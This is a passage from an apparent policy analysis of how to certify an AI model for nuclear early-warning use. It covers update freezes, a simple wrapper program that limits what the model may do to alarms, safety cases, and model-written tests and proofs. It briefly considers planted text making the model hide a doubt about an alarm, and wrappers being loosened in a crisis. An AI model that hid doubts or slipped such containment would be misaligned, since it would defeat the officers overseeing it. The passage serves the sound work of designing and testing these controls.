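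Forbidding updates would let a model build up a record, and the warning network already has boards that control changes. But the record would grow slowly. Ten years without a false alarm would show only that false alarms came less than once every 3.3 years on average. The satellites feeding the model would change every few years, opponents would have a decade to study it or models like it, and officers would be using a 2026 model in 2036. If the developer found a serious flaw, the centre would have to choose between keeping a model with a known fault and switching to an untested one. Forbidding updates is probably still worthwhile, because without it there would be no record at all.

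A government could also limit the model to giving advice and leave existing software to raise the alarms. The model could then do harm only by influencing people. Research on automation bias shows that this is still a risk, so certifiers would have to test officers working with the model rather than the model alone.

Models used for advice may also go uncertified, because the standards in the 2011 rules apply to the warning network and its data. A model that summarised diplomatic cables for analysts might be outside that network. The boards that scrutinise a new radar display might then never examine the model, even if it had more influence on how officers read the display.

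### Wrapping the model in simple software

Engineers can sometimes avoid the need to trust a complicated component by surrounding it with a simple one. Suppose a short program stands between the model and the officers and enforces one rule about what the model may do to the alarms of the existing system. The rule alone determines which errors can increase:

| What the model may do | False alarms reaching officers | Attacks missed |
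|---|---|---|
| Veto an existing alarm | No more than now | Could rise, up to every attack |
| Raise an alarm of its own | Could rise by any amount | No more than now |
| Attach a comment only | Same as now | Same as now |

In the first row, an alarm requires a signal from both the existing system and the model, so it can occur only on days when the existing system alone would have raised one. This is true however badly the model behaves, and certifiers can confirm it by checking the short program, without testing the model.

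But the guarantee covers only what the model cannot do, so it doesn't show how well the model will do the job the buyer wants it for. Suppose the existing system raises one false alarm in 1,000 days, and the buyer hopes the model will veto 99% of them, which would meet the target of one in 100,000 days. To demonstrate that rate, the model would have to veto about 300 false alarms without missing one. At one false alarm per 1,000 days, that would take 300,000 days, or about 820 years again.

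Lesser alarms would accumulate much faster. NORAD held 255 conferences about possible threats in 1983, and at that rate 300 cases would take 14 months. But officers resolved most of these alarms with little trouble, so a model could dismiss all 300 and still fail on the rare one that looks like an attack. The veto would also require evidence that the model would not dismiss real attacks, which only simulations can provide.

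Rules that contain a system also tend to loosen in an emergency. Hayes describes how, in peacetime, operators in the units that send theatre warnings must take two separate actions to release a missile report, so that nobody sends one by accident. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The change makes sense when troops have minutes to take cover. A wrapper around a warning model would come under the same pressure, and a commander might let the model send alarms directly in the conditions in which it had been tested least.

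### Arguing that a system is safe

If testing alone cannot establish safety, certifiers can require the developer to argue that the model is safe, and then look for flaws in the argument. Such an argument, called a safety case, consists of a main claim, the smaller claims it depends on, and evidence for each. British regulators have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and, since the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, for offshore oil platforms. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed structured safety cases for AI.

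For a model that only comments on alarms, the main claim might be that adding it does not make leaders more likely to believe a false warning. That would depend on at least four further claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The model cannot create or delete an alarm. | A proof about the wrapper |
| The version in service is the version that testers examined. | A digital fingerprint of the model's files |
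| Planted text cannot make the model hide a doubt about an alarm. | Attacks by skilled testers |
| Officers with the model reject at least as many false alarms as officers without it. | Controlled exercises |

The support for these claims is uneven. Engineers can settle the first two almost completely. Support for the third depends on how hard the testers tried, and support for the fourth, which matters most, depends on how closely an exercise resembles a real crisis.

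Even a good case leaves some doubt, and for very rare events a little doubt matters a great deal. Suppose certifiers are 99% sure that the argument is sound and the model's false-alarm rate is one in 100,000 days. If the argument is flawed, the rate is one in 1,000. The expected daily rate is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00002

or one in 50,000 days. A 1% chance that the argument is wrong doubles the risk, and few people could honestly claim to be more than 99% sure about an argument involving a frontier model.

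Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the crash, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. A developer trying to win a contract would have an even stronger reason to assume its model was safe, which is an argument for having someone else try to refute the safety case.

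The risk framework in the policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists is more of a programme for collecting evidence. The memo calls for testing how often a model makes things up when given data like those it would handle in service, which may be highly classified. It also calls for testers to watch operators use the system when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and to attack the system to see how it and its operators respond. These tests would supply evidence for the two weakest claims in the example above. The memo does not propose a pass mark, so officials would still have to decide how many errors are too many.

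Under the memo's plan, five defence and nuclear bodies would write the framework, and Strategic Command would carry it out with the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Strategic Command knows the work best, but it would also use the system, so an independent report from an office such as DOT&E would be valuable. The memo also proposes adding Pentagon AI specialists to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates warheads and delivery systems. The gap in the surety rules suggests that the bodies that approve warning equipment need those specialists at least as much.

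### Tests and proofs written by models

Capable models might make certification easier by helping to test the warning model. A model could write thousands of crisis scenarios, vary them in matched pairs, and search for inputs that make the warning model fail. Any failure it found would be real evidence of a flaw, even though a model wrote the test. Finding no failures would be weaker evidence of reliability, particularly if the two models shared training data and so missed the same possibilities.

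People would also have to check the tests. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that new Pentagon rules took effect on 8 September 2026. They treat AI-generated code as unverified input and require the same sort of review for AI-written automated tests as for human-written code. Humans must approve changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. Reviewing 10,000 generated scenarios at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Reviewers could check a random sample instead, which would be enough to spot careless errors but not to notice that a whole type of crisis was missing.

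Mathematical proof avoids the reviewing problem. A proof that a program always obeys a stated rule covers every input, not just the tested ones. A simple program can check the proof, even if the model that wrote it was unreliable, biased or hostile, so people would need to read only the rule. Engineers have avoided proving much software correct because the work is slow and expensive. A model that did it cheaply could improve the wrapper, the message-handling software and perhaps much of the existing warning network. A proven check that every number on the screen matched a sensor's report would probably have caught the stray digits of June 1980.

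The proof would still depend on someone writing the rule to be proved. "Show no missile count that the sensors did not send" can be written as a rule about the program's inputs and outputs, but "report an attack only if there is one" depends on a foreign government's intentions, which appear nowhere in the program. Researchers can prove some narrower properties of neural networks, such as that no change to the input below a certain size will alter an answer, but mainly for networks far smaller than a frontier model. Even then, as in adversarial training, they have to specify the allowed changes in advance.
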